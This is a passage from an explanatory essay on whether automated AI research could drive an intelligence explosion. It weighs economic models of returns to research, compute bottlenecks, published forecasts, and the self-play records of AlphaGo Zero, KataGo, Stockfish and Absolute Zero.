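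A loop might also find a new field and fail to recognize it. Dwarkesh Patel made this point in *Grant Sanderson*, a June 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast in which he talks with the maker of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. Their example is group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. In the eighteenth century, Joseph-Louis Lagrange noticed that whether a polynomial equation has a formula for its solutions is connected to how certain expressions behave when their variables are swapped. He did not settle whether equations of degree five have such a formula. About fifty years later, Niels Abel proved that they do not, and Évariste Galois soon took the idea of symmetry much further.

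Galois's work, unlike Abel's proof, grew into group theory. But the papers Galois submitted were incomplete and hard to follow, and the academy rejected them. An automatic proof checker would also have rejected them, while accepting Abel's proof and giving Lagrange no credit. The value of group theory became clear only over about a century, as physicists and later cryptographers found uses for it. Patel concluded in June that training models to make such discoveries would probably take something different from current reinforcement learning, though he expected that someone might find a way fairly soon.

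In November, Patel replied to Ord that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without these abilities, which implies that lacking them had not held AI back much. Patel added that fifteen years of progress in deep learning had needed little new theory.

The reply works for questions that people have already asked. Mathematicians had already posed the Navier–Stokes problem and the 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave its model. AI research has many such questions too, such as how to reach the same held-out loss with less compute, and a loop that could only answer these would still be very valuable. The reply is weaker when a laboratory needs to discover that it has been measuring the wrong thing. It also depends on the next stage of AI needing as little theory as the last one, the same point on which Benson-Tilsen and Demski disagree.

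Ord's premise may soon stop being true. He warned that AI might take over these activities "very swiftly". On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sanderson imagined two ways of proving the Riemann hypothesis. A proof might connect two existing fields, which he expected language models to be good at, or it might need a large body of new theory, like the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He thought an AI capable of the second kind would be so intelligent that it would probably affect the wider economy. If mathematicians come to see the November 2026 proof as the second kind, it will be the evidence of new theory-building that Ord could not find in August.

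### Research taste

Research taste is skill at judging, before the results are known, which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Around the start of 2025, when OpenAI's o1 was the leading reasoning model, some skeptics argued that taste, along with computing power, limited AI research. A laboratory can test thousands of changes on small models but can afford few large training runs, and a badly chosen change in one of them can waste millions of dollars.

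They also argued that small experiments are a poor guide to what will help large models. A change that fixes a weakness of small models may do nothing for a large model without that weakness. Other changes help only large models and look useless in a small test. For instance, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards would have done little for a model as weak as GPT-2, because it would almost never have solved a hard problem.

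The chosen changes then have to work together. One may need the network's internal values in one format, while another saves time by keeping them in a different one. Somebody who understands the whole system has to drop one change or redesign both. The skeptics said that if ordinary engineering were the bottleneck, rich laboratories would already have hired enough engineers to remove it. They estimated that even ten times as much engineering would at most double the overall pace.

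The usual reply is that engineering makes up most of the labor. Many researchers have reasonably good taste, and AI companies seem to want fast engineers about as much as they want research scientists. Good engineers run more experiments and also reduce the computing each one needs. The point about hiring is also weak, because no company has ever been able to hire engineers who work day and night at ten times human speed for almost no pay.

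Such labor was already affordable, although the models were not yet good enough to do it. Fifty copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each writing 70 tokens a second for a quarter of the year, would have cost about $400,000, comparable to an engineer's salary. If the company spent the same amount on experiments, each copy would have had $8,000 a year, about enough to rent one high-end graphics processor for the hours it spent waiting for results. The copies would therefore have been limited to small experiments, and their value would have depended on how well small results carry over to large models. Some evidence suggests that many do. Newer training methods generally seem to beat older ones at both small and large scale, and the changes Karpathy's agent found on a tiny model also sped up a somewhat larger one.

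Much of the disagreement comes down to one number. Let *s* be the share of research time that goes into judgement, and suppose AI makes everything else ten times as fast. The overall speedup is then

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/10)

The skeptics' limit of a doubling corresponds to judgement taking about 44% of research time (*s*). If judgement takes only 10%, research goes about five times as fast. Experiments that need little compute can also reduce the need for taste, since a loop that can test a hundred ideas does not have to guess which three are best. This does not work for full-scale training runs.

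So the reply rebuts the claim that more engineering would add little, at least if *s* is small. It does not show that language models have taste, in which the skeptics had seen almost no improvement between GPT-3 and o1. It mostly makes that lack of improvement less important. But neither side's numbers imply a wall for a laboratory that still employs people, because work continues at least at its old speed as long as human researchers supply the judgement. The argument predicts a wall only for a loop that runs without them, and only if its models never learn to judge ideas well.

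### Discoveries that stay narrow

Another objection grants that automated loops will make discoveries but doubts that these will add up to general ability. A reader commenting on the 2025 debate cited AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary search system, as evidence that language models can find solutions no human had proposed, and noted that these solutions were easy to check. Results in machine-learning research can also be scored, so a loop could use such discoveries to improve its own model. Some skeptics argue that if models can make discoveries only where there is a score, the improved model will have the same limitation, and repeating the process will not remove it. They add that success on scored problems is not evidence that models can make discoveries in open-ended work.

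This treats a limit on the researcher as a limit on what the research produces. A person with no medical training can design a network that learns to read X-rays, and evolution produced general intelligence without understanding anything. Patel's main reply, which he also gave to Wu, is that learning methods invented for narrow tasks, such as the transformer, can work on many others. He adds that GPT-6 does almost everything far better than GPT-3 did, even though it is still narrow by human standards. It can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot do his video editor's job. Patel expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as separates those two models.

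The reply shows that the catch-22 does not rule out self-improvement leading to general ability. In practice, it is still difficult to give the loop a score that rises for general methods and not for narrow tricks. The improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-6 does not show what a loop could have achieved from its own scores, because companies were deploying their models and training them on many specific skills during that time.

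Reed (2026) bases the forecast in *The Goodhart Singularity* on this difficulty. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but thinks a data center of automated researchers, cut off from the economy, would become superhuman at its benchmarks and still be unable to cure Alzheimer's disease or run a large company. He believes it is "impossible to get good at most things without practice", and that AI companies lack the data for their models to practice most things.

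The missing data is a record of people doing the work. Code is unusual because the text that programmers leave behind is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He finds that Claude writes well about the card game Dominion, which has a great deal of strategy advice online, but is not great at playing it. He also cites accounts of companies building training tasks, in which an engineer may spend a week on a task that fixes a single observed failure. He argues that companies would not need to do this if skills spread easily from one task to another.

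Reed considers several ways around the problem. Better learning methods could get more from each example, but they cannot help where there are no examples. Simulations need someone to check that they are realistic, and an isolated system cannot do that for a task it does not yet understand. For some tasks, he thinks the information does not exist until people act. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that what customers want becomes known only through what they buy. The last option is an AI that learns quickly enough on the job to need no practice in advance. Reed replies that a loop could not determine which of two such learning methods was better without testing them on a varied set of real problems.

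This last step is the most doubtful. Patel suggests testing how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen. That test measures learning itself, and a loop could run it on thousands of games without any customers. Reed could object that games, unlike companies, have clear rules and quick feedback, so a method that learns games quickly might fail at running a company. His argument does not show that it would fail, and experiments would have to settle that. Reed's case is stronger for work that depends on facts nobody has collected, such as which drone design would help most in a particular war.

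The mathematical breakthroughs came after Reed's essay and fit it fairly well. Mathematics, like code, is work that people do largely in text, and a computer can check a formal proof. A model that became good at a job without records or practice would be better evidence against him. Patel's remark about his video editor suggests that, by November 2026, this had not happened for at least one ordinary job.

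Even if Reed is right, companies would overcome the barrier he describes as they deployed AI and collected data from its use. He does not think superintelligence is impossible, and he notes that an AI company could also build its own factories and record its workers, at great expense. One reader of the essay objected that companies will keep deploying AI in the easiest industries first, and that its general ability will grow as they do. Progress outside the scored tasks would then depend on how fast deployment spreads, and more computing power for the research loop would do little to change that.

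## The case for falling returns without a wall

An automated research loop can keep finding improvements for as long as it runs and still become very slow. People who expect this accept much of the case for search, and their argument does not require language models to lack insight. They think each gain will take more research than the last. The pace of progress then depends on whether better AI increases research effort faster than the amount needed for each gain rises.

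In 1965, I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, as quoted in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. He did not consider that each improved designer may face a harder design problem. An early reply from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy center, compares machine design to chess, where returns diminish. If a machine's intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current level, it improves itself forever, but its intelligence after time *T* is only about *T* log *T*, which rises barely faster than a straight line. This shows that Good's conclusion does not follow automatically, though it leaves open how quickly returns fall in AI research.

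Economists have measured the returns to research in other fields. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) studied a range of industries, products and firms, and found that research effort was rising substantially while progress per researcher fell sharply. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. So progress can stay steady while returns fall, if the number of researchers keeps growing.

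Not all economists accept the general finding. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes work by Fort and coauthors, who used more than four decades of data on American firms and found that, if anything, firms now get more ideas per research dollar. Part of the disagreement may come from measurement, since a patent counts once however much it improves a product.

### A model of the feedback loop

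Let *S* be the level of AI software, measured by how much a laboratory can get out of a fixed amount of computing, and let *E* be research effort. In the standard model, the percentage growth of *S* per year is proportional to

*E* / *S*^*b*

The exponent *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 1, a laboratory whose software has doubled needs twice the effort for its next 1% gain. If *b* is 2, it needs four times the effort.

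While people do the research, *E* grows as fast as laboratories can hire. Once AI does all of it, *E* grows in step with *S*, because doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. The growth rate of *S* is then proportional to *S*^(1 − *b*), and each doubling of *S* takes 2^(*b* − 1) times as long as the one before. The usual measure is *r* = 1/*b*, the returns to research effort, which is roughly the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

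| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | about 510 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | about 12 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.25 | 0.87 times | about 2.9 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | about 1.7 years |

The dividing line is *r* = 1. Below it, each doubling takes longer than the last, but progress never stops, and the software eventually passes any level. At *r* = 0.5, the software gains the same absolute amount every six months, so it improves linearly rather than explosively. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take five centuries.

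Above the line, each doubling comes sooner than the last. At *r* = 2, the doublings shorten so fast that infinitely many would fit into about 20 months. That cannot happen, so the mathematical model must break down first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives one reason, which is that each trip around the loop takes time. Growth can become infinite by a fixed date only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. In the example, the tenth doubling would take about eight days and the twentieth about six hours, which leaves little time to train a new language model. The same paper describes an intermediate case in which growth is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

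*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper by nine economists, applies the same reasoning to a wider set of feedback effects. People use "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build better AI, for anything from a coding assistant to an intelligence explosion. The paper instead defines a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI speeds up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labor or training compute. A laboratory could replace all its researchers with AI and still not achieve this, because *r* could be below 1.

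*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, using a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. Above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 it fades. A laboratory's current speed of progress does not show whether its number is above 1. A productive laboratory can advance quickly with a number below 1, and a feedback loop can pass 1 some time before anyone sees an acceleration.

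### Estimates of *r*

Past progress gives a way to estimate *r*. If software improves at a steady percentage rate while ideas get harder to find, effort must be growing just fast enough to compensate. In that case, *r* equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort.

The history of chips shows why ideas getting harder to find does not rule out an explosion. Over about forty years, chip density doubled about twenty times, while the 18-fold rise in researchers amounts to just over four doublings. That gives an *r* of nearly 5. If denser chips had supplied the research effort in proportion to their density, chip progress would have accelerated despite the falling returns that Bloom and colleagues found.

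The estimates for AI are much closer to 1. From late 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models improved about threefold a year. Computing accounted for roughly two thirds of the cost of research, so total effort, weighted by cost, grew about 3.2-fold a year, which makes *r* about 0.95. With published papers as the measure of effort, the central estimates are above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and highest for language models. The uncertainty is wide, and the estimates as a group fall on both sides of 1.

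Better statistics alone would not remove this uncertainty, because both measures of effort leave things out. OpenAI's staff and computing do not include the outside research it draws on. Counts of papers on language also leave out relevant work from other fields. For example, the transformer uses residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, and that idea owes a lot to work on images. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at the companies, so including it would lower the growth of effort and raise *r*. Output is also hard to measure. The estimate for OpenAI assumes that software improved at a constant rate, although reasoning models may have sped it up.

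Even a precise estimate of *r* would describe a period in which effort grew a few-fold each year, whereas automation could multiply effort by thousands in a year. The model also treats smarter researchers as equivalent to more researchers. This is clearly wrong at the extremes, since no number of copies of GPT-2 could do the work of one good scientist. If intelligence matters more than numbers, *r* could be well above the estimates. But if intelligence has been improving more slowly than efficiency, an *r* that measures progress in intelligence would be lower.

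The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have since fitted their own model. According to Smith's (2026) summary in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they found that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress costs more in research spending and that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. This supports a positive *b*, which the example of chips shows does not by itself put *r* below 1.

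### Computing as a bottleneck

The simple model assumes that effort doubles when the number of AI researchers doubles. But researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and running more copies of a model does not produce more chips. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. It is zero for left and right shoes, because an extra left shoe is useless without a right one, and high for butter and margarine. At an elasticity of 1, adding more of either input always helps, but by less each time.

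The differences become enormous when one input grows much faster than the other. Suppose labor and computing start out equally important, and a laboratory gets a million times as much labor with the same chips. At an elasticity of 0.5, its research effort at most doubles, however much labor it adds. At 1, effort rises a thousandfold, and at 2, about 250,000-fold. Even at 0.5, capability could keep rising, because research would continue at up to twice the old effort, though each further gain would be harder.

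For AI, the intermediate case is enough to change the forecast. If the elasticity is 1 and computing contributes two thirds of research effort, doubling the number of AI researchers raises effort by only 26%. This cuts the effective value of *r* to a third of what it was. The estimate for OpenAI falls from 0.95 to about 0.32, and the central estimates from paper counts also fall below 1. Each doubling of OpenAI's software would then take about 1.6 times as long as the last.

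Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity. They fitted two versions of the model to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and got opposite results. One difficulty is deciding what counts as more computing for research. A laboratory with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many experiments on small models, but no more full-scale experiments than before if its leading model also takes ten times as much computing to train. Computing is therefore a weaker constraint if results from small models carry over to large ones. Better software also helps by reducing the computing each experiment needs, unless experiments grow to match.

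### What eight times as much code means

A large gain in one part of the work can obscure a bottleneck in another. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In July, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what this might mean for research as a whole.

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps only with coding, and that the new code is as good as the old. If the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1, a researcher's output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

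The elasticity is unknown, but the eightfold rise in code limits what it can be. If code and other work had to stay in fixed proportion, a researcher who got code instantly could spend the whole day on the other half of the job, which would double that work and leave a use for only twice as much code. At an elasticity of 0.5, an eightfold rise is possible, but agents would have to make coding 23 times as fast, and researchers would spend only 17% of their time on it. At an elasticity of 3, coding would be about four times as fast and take up 95% of their time. The gain in output is similar in both cases, at 2.75 times and 3.07 times. This is partly a coincidence, because the effect of the elasticity nearly cancels out when the amount of code rises about 7.4 times, which is close to eight.

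The assumption about code quality is more fragile:

- AI may write more lines for the same function. In a METR trial with open-source developers in early 2025, the central estimate was 1.83 times as many lines, with a range from 1.22 to 2.57.
- Researchers may ask for code that they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between the tasks in a project.
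- Agents may speed up routine code more than the code that matters most. Allowing for this lowers the gain to between 2.3 and 2.7 times, and adding the central estimate for wordiness lowers it to about two.

Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5 times, but some colleagues at METR think even that is too high. One suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and half of it might have very little value. If so, Anthropic's researchers would be producing only about 2.7 times as much useful code, and their output would be about 1.6 times as high.

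Limited computing reduces the effect further. Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research rises with labor to the power 0.55 and with computing to the power 0.45. With computing held fixed, a 2.8-fold gain in researcher output speeds up research 1.8-fold, and the more skeptical 1.6-fold gain speeds it up 1.3-fold. This could explain why Anthropic said in April that AI was well short of doubling the pace of its progress, and that the speedup was mainly in engineering rather than research judgement.

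Kwa does not find these numbers reassuring, because computing power has been tripling every year rather than staying fixed. By the same formula, that growth raises research effort about 1.6-fold a year without any help from AI. If computing power grew eightfold over two years while researchers became 3.5 times as productive, research effort would rise about fivefold. A loop with *r* below 1 can therefore support rapid progress as long as companies keep buying chips at this rate, but progress would slow if spending levelled off.

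### Naam's estimate of the shortfall

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) estimated in September that the loop in which AI helps improve AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If the threshold is a strength of 1, the current loop is between 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.2, a 10% improvement would lead to a further 2%, then 0.4%, and so on, for a total of about 12.5%. Without more people, chips or money, the gains would soon fade.

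As part of his evidence, Naam noted in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. If the extra tokens were the only cause, each doubling of token use brought about 7% more experiments. This suggests steeply diminishing returns, but the number of experiments is an incomplete measure of progress. Chips limit how many experiments a laboratory can run, and agents may have made each one larger or better designed. Naam also noted that OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than coding benchmarks would suggest, and he saw no sign yet of runaway acceleration.

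The figure of five to ten depends on the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and on the values Naam put into it. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors describe its calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They say the most uncertain part, which also matters most for research loops, is how much an increase in AI capability speeds up algorithmic progress. Errors in such a calculation can grow quickly because the effects of each link in the causal chain multiply. If four links were each 1.5 times as strong as Naam assumed, the whole loop would be about five times as strong, enough to close the gap at the low end of the estimate.

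The two economists list several reasons an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data, computing or experiments, and AI skills too specialized to help with the rest of the work. They do not think the evidence for any of these is overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's essay, said in his introduction that the case necessarily rests on many assumptions and that he was agnostic about the conclusion. METR has since attributed most of a measured acceleration at Anthropic to AI, which weakens Naam's point that no speedup is visible. Naam calls the calibration tentative, asks for better data and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He also expects progress to be extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology.

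The estimate is most useful as a rough description of a loop in which people still do much of the research. It is less useful for a loop that needs no people, because the feedback should strengthen as AI takes over more of the research. Naam correctly replies that full automation would leave the diminishing returns in place, but this does not show that they would still outweigh the feedback, which the calibration was supposed to determine.

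### Lambert's friction

Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion from experience training language models. He argues that an intelligence explosion requires that models build their successors in a closed loop, that improvements grow with each generation, and that no efficiency is lost. He expects models to become central to AI development but thinks friction will undermine all three conditions. As a laboratory puts more computing power and agents into a problem, more of their work is wasted or repeated. Lambert therefore expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.5 in the simple model.

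His first source of friction is that automated research is too narrow. An agent can lower the held-out loss of a small model, as in Karpathy's autoresearch, but a lower loss does not always make a model more useful. The best researchers get many ideas to work together in one system and trade off many scores at once. Lambert says over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at other tasks. An agent that quickly gets most of the available gain may therefore have done only a small part of the work.

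He also borrows an argument from Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, who described a "complexity brake" that makes further progress harder as scientists understand more about intelligence. Allen's evidence was that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is weak support for a claim about AI, since patents depend on law and business as well as discovery, and the firm-level data of Fort and coauthors suggest the opposite.

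Lambert's account explains where losses could come from but does not measure them. Some of the friction may be temporary. Better coordination might reduce how often agents repeat each other's work, just as Qu and Lu's loop improved once it stopped returning to the same options. Lambert also accepts that coding agents will bring a year or more of rapid progress. By September, in *Where I stand on RSI* (2026), he described thousands of agents working fairly productively at the leading laboratories, but still called himself a moderate on where this would lead.

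### Erdil and Kokotajlo

In November, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, discussed the odds of an intelligence explosion with Dwarkesh Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Patel summarizes Erdil as giving about a 20% chance of one that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. In the conversation, Erdil says 10% to 20% over the next three years.

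Erdil traces the difference to how far AI can drive its own progress when a laboratory has a fixed pool of computing and a roughly fixed amount of real data. Better AI uses these resources more efficiently, which produces still better AI. For an explosion, this feedback would have to continue through many orders of magnitude before it ran out, delivering something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks this is possible, but that the evidence is too thin to make it likely. His median date for full automation is 2040.

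Kokotajlo thinks laboratories are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. After that, he expects progress to accelerate, probably by a lot, and current weaknesses, such as models' need for large amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly. In terms of the model, he expects *r* to be high enough, and computing replaceable enough, for the loop to speed up. Published estimates cannot settle whether it will, because they fall on both sides of the threshold before any correction for computing, and the size of that correction is disputed. Neither forecast depends on a hard wall, and Patel notes that the two men do not consider the gap between their probabilities huge.

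### Search that keeps succeeding and still slows down

The same model covers the arithmetic of repeated attempts. Suppose that every success improves the software by 1% and that the number of experiments a loop can run grows in proportion to *S*. The chance *p* that an experiment succeeds falls as the easy improvements run out, and *b* describes how fast it falls.

Karpathy's agent succeeded about once in 35 attempts. If *b* is 2, one doubling of the software lowers the success rate to one in 140, and five doublings lower it to one in about 36,000. By then the loop can run 32 times as many experiments but needs 1,024 times as many for each success, so each 1% gain takes 32 times as long as at the start. Progress slows this much even though more attempts could solve every problem the loop reaches. If *b* is 0.5, the same five doublings raise the number of attempts per success less than sixfold,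 and each gain comes almost six times as fast as at the start.

The search argument therefore requires more than a chance of success (*p*) above zero. For progress to continue at the same pace without more chips, *p* must fall no faster than the number of attempts rises. Training on past successes can partly offset the fall in *p*.

Doubling the number of agents working at once may also less than double the work they do. If *N* agents do the work of only *N*^λ, where λ is less than 1, then *r* becomes λ/*b*. With *b* at 0.8 and no loss from working in parallel (λ = 1), *r* is 1.25 and progress accelerates. If λ is 0.5, so that a hundred agents do the work of ten, *r* falls to about 0.63 and progress slows.

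Naam argues that the losses are large. In the experiments he reviews, larger groups of agents solved many problems faster but improved much less at solving harder ones, and the gains sometimes seemed to level off. Speed is still useful to a laboratory, which could repeat the research loop more often. Naam acknowledges that the evidence is sparse, and one of his charts extends the measured trend to a billion agents. A better way to divide research problems could change the trend well before that point, though he suspects that some machine learning problems may not divide easily.

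## What selection by self-play has achieved

Board games offer the longest record of programs improving by automatic selection. In self-play selection, two versions of a program play a match and the stronger one is kept. A match is an unusually clear test because the rules determine the winner and nobody has to judge the quality of play. The test also gets harder as the programs improve, because each new version has to beat the best one so far. A match can still show which of two programs is stronger when both are far better than any human, whereas a fixed set of exam questions can't measure further improvement once a system answers them all correctly.

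Luck affects single games, so a fair test needs many of them. Programmers measure strength in Elo points. A player who is *d* points ahead can expect to score a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 200 Elo points gives an expected score of 76%, a lead of 35 points gives 55%, and a lead of two points gives 50.3%. A few dozen games are enough to detect the 200-point lead. If no games were drawn, detecting the two-point lead with reasonable confidence would take about 120,000 games.

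### AlphaGo Zero

The best-known case is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind presented in 2017. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) describes how it learned starting from random play, with no human games to imitate. Its neural network takes a position as input and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before moving, the program uses the network to look ahead through likely continuations, which usually finds a much stronger move than the network would choose alone. Training then adjusts the network to match the lookahead's choices and to predict the winner. The improved network makes the next lookahead stronger, and the cycle repeats.

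After every 1,000 training steps, AlphaGo Zero's latest network played 400 games against the best network so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55%. The margin guarded against luck, since a network of equal strength would pass about 2% of the time. It also blocked most small gains, because a network 10 Elo points stronger would pass only about 7% of the time. This did little harm, because training continued after a rejection and small gains could add up until a later network passed. A loop that discards every rejected change cannot accumulate gains this way.

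After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0. A larger network that trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. According to DeepMind (2017), AlphaGo Master had defeated the world number one, Ke Jie.

AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer variations that nobody had known. For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a second network on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. So a loop with a clean score can go well past human knowledge without a human example of each new idea.

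However, most of the learning came from the lookahead rather than from the matches between networks. The final network had an Elo rating of 3,055 alone and 5,185 with lookahead, so the program always had much better moves to learn from than its own first guesses. People also designed the learning system, including two improvements that self-play did not find. In a separate comparison, Silver and colleagues found that a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points and that merging two networks into one added about 600 more.

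### KataGo

KataGo is closer to AI research, because its designer set out to improve the learning method. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) compares it with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of DeepMind's approach. ELF used about 74 years of graphics-processor time. KataGo became the stronger player after 19 days on fewer than 30 processors of the same type, which is about 1.4 years of processor time, or about one-fiftieth as much.

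To find out where the saving came from, Wu removed one group of changes at a time and measured how much longer training took to reach the same strength.

| Change | Saving in training time |
|---|---|
| Predicting who will own each point on the board, and the final score | 1.65 times |
| Letting the network combine information from the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Extra inputs and shortcuts specific to Go | 1.55 times |
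| Mixing deep and shallow lookahead within a game | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Exploring unlikely moves without learning to play the bad ones | 1.25 times |

The largest saving came from a form of partial credit. A lost game shows only that something went wrong somewhere in a couple of hundred moves. If the network also has to predict who will own each of the board's 361 points, its errors show which region it got wrong.

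The six savings multiply to a factor of about 9.1, which leaves a factor of more than five of the 50 unexplained. Wu attributes this gap partly to differences in engineering and partly to the tests being too short, since several changes were still becoming more valuable when the tests ended. The figure of 50 is also based on a rough measure of computing. Even so, KataGo supports the view that modest improvements can combine into a very large one. No single change saved even half the training time, and Wu adapted several of them from earlier work on Go or image recognition.

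In the same experiments, three of the changes had little effect early in training and helped more later. An automated research loop that judged each change after a few minutes, as Karpathy's autoresearch does, might have rejected all three. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) took several ideas from KataGo and notes that their usefulness depends on the game.

 

KataGo tested new networks less strictly than AlphaGo Zero did. A new network replaced the current one if it won at least 100 of 200 games against it, so an equally strong network would pass about half the time. A network with only a 45% chance of winning each game would still pass about 9% of the time. The test mainly prevented setbacks, and the improvement came from training.

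Success at self-play can also hide weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained specifically to beat KataGo, then the strongest public Go program. They succeeded, even though KataGo's latest networks had trained for more than 15,000 processor-days. A program that plays only itself learns to avoid the mistakes it knows how to punish, and its score doesn't reveal the others.

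### Stockfish

Stockfish, an open-source chess program, is developed by selecting changes to its code through self-play. Volunteers propose changes, and a public testing system called Fishtest plays the changed program against the current one on computers that other volunteers lend. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that Fishtest uses a sequential test, which has no fixed number of games. The test compares two hypotheses as results come in, for example that a change adds nothing and that it adds two Elo points. With an error rate of 5% in each direction, it stops once the results are about 19 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. Bad changes fail quickly, which leaves more computing time for close cases.

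Changes are usually tested in fast games and then in slower ones. The slower games filter out changes that help only when the program has little time per move, much as a laboratory might check whether an improvement to a small model still holds on a larger one.

This process has kept producing gains for many years. The Stockfish team measured version 6 as 50 Elo points stronger than version 5, and version 7 as about 60 points stronger than version 6. In 2025, Stockfish 17.1 gained up to 20 points over its predecessor and won nearly twice as many pairs of games as it lost. These figures don't reliably show how much progress has slowed, because the time between releases varies and very strong programs draw more of their games, which shrinks the rating differences between them.

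Stockfish's largest change of method came from outside the project. For most of its history, the program evaluated positions with rules that people had written and tuned. In 2020 its developers adopted NNUE, a small neural network that the programmer Yu Nasu had invented two years earlier for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Each move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update its earlier calculation instead of starting over. This makes the network fast enough to evaluate millions of positions on an ordinary processor.

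One measurement suggests that Stockfish's endgame play had plateaued despite years of accepted changes, and that switching to NNUE ended the plateau. Stockfish can consult tables of perfectly solved endgames, and it benefits more from them when its own endgame play is weaker. Stockfish's *Useful data* puts the benefit at between 14 and 17 Elo points for every version from 6 to 11. The benefit fell to about 7 points in version 12, the first to use NNUE, rose to 11 in version 13, and dropped to under 3 by version 15.

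People who expect search to stall can therefore point out that tuning the old rules did not produce NNUE. People who expect it to continue can reply that Fishtest's existing tests were enough to identify the better method, and that language models are good at combining ideas in this way, by borrowing from a related game. That reply is reasonable but limited, because Fishtest only judges proposals that people thought of. Its record is strong evidence that a good verifier is valuable, but weak evidence about whether a language model would have proposed NNUE. Selection resumed after NNUE was introduced. According to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, new networks, including those with different sizes and inputs, now go through the same fast and slow tests as any other change.

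### Language models that set their own problems

A match between two copies of a language model can't show which is better at mathematics, so researchers usually give the copies different roles. One, the proposer, makes up problems, and the other, the solver, attempts them. Ideally, the proposer keeps finding problems slightly beyond the solver's current ability, just as an improving opponent in Go keeps the game challenging.

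*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2025) used one model to both propose and solve problems, with a Python interpreter as the verifier. Each problem involves a program, an input and the resulting output. The solver sees part of this and has to work out the rest, such as the output or an input that would produce it. The system checks answers by running the program, so it doesn't need human solutions.

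The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on the share of attempts, *r*, in which the solver succeeds:

- If *r* is 0 or 1, the proposer earns nothing, because the problem is either too hard or too easy to teach the solver anything.
- Otherwise it earns 1 − *r*.

The formula gives the proposer the highest reward for problems that the solver can barely solve. If the solver makes eight attempts, the proposer gets a reward of 0.5 for a problem solved four times and 0.875 for one solved only once.

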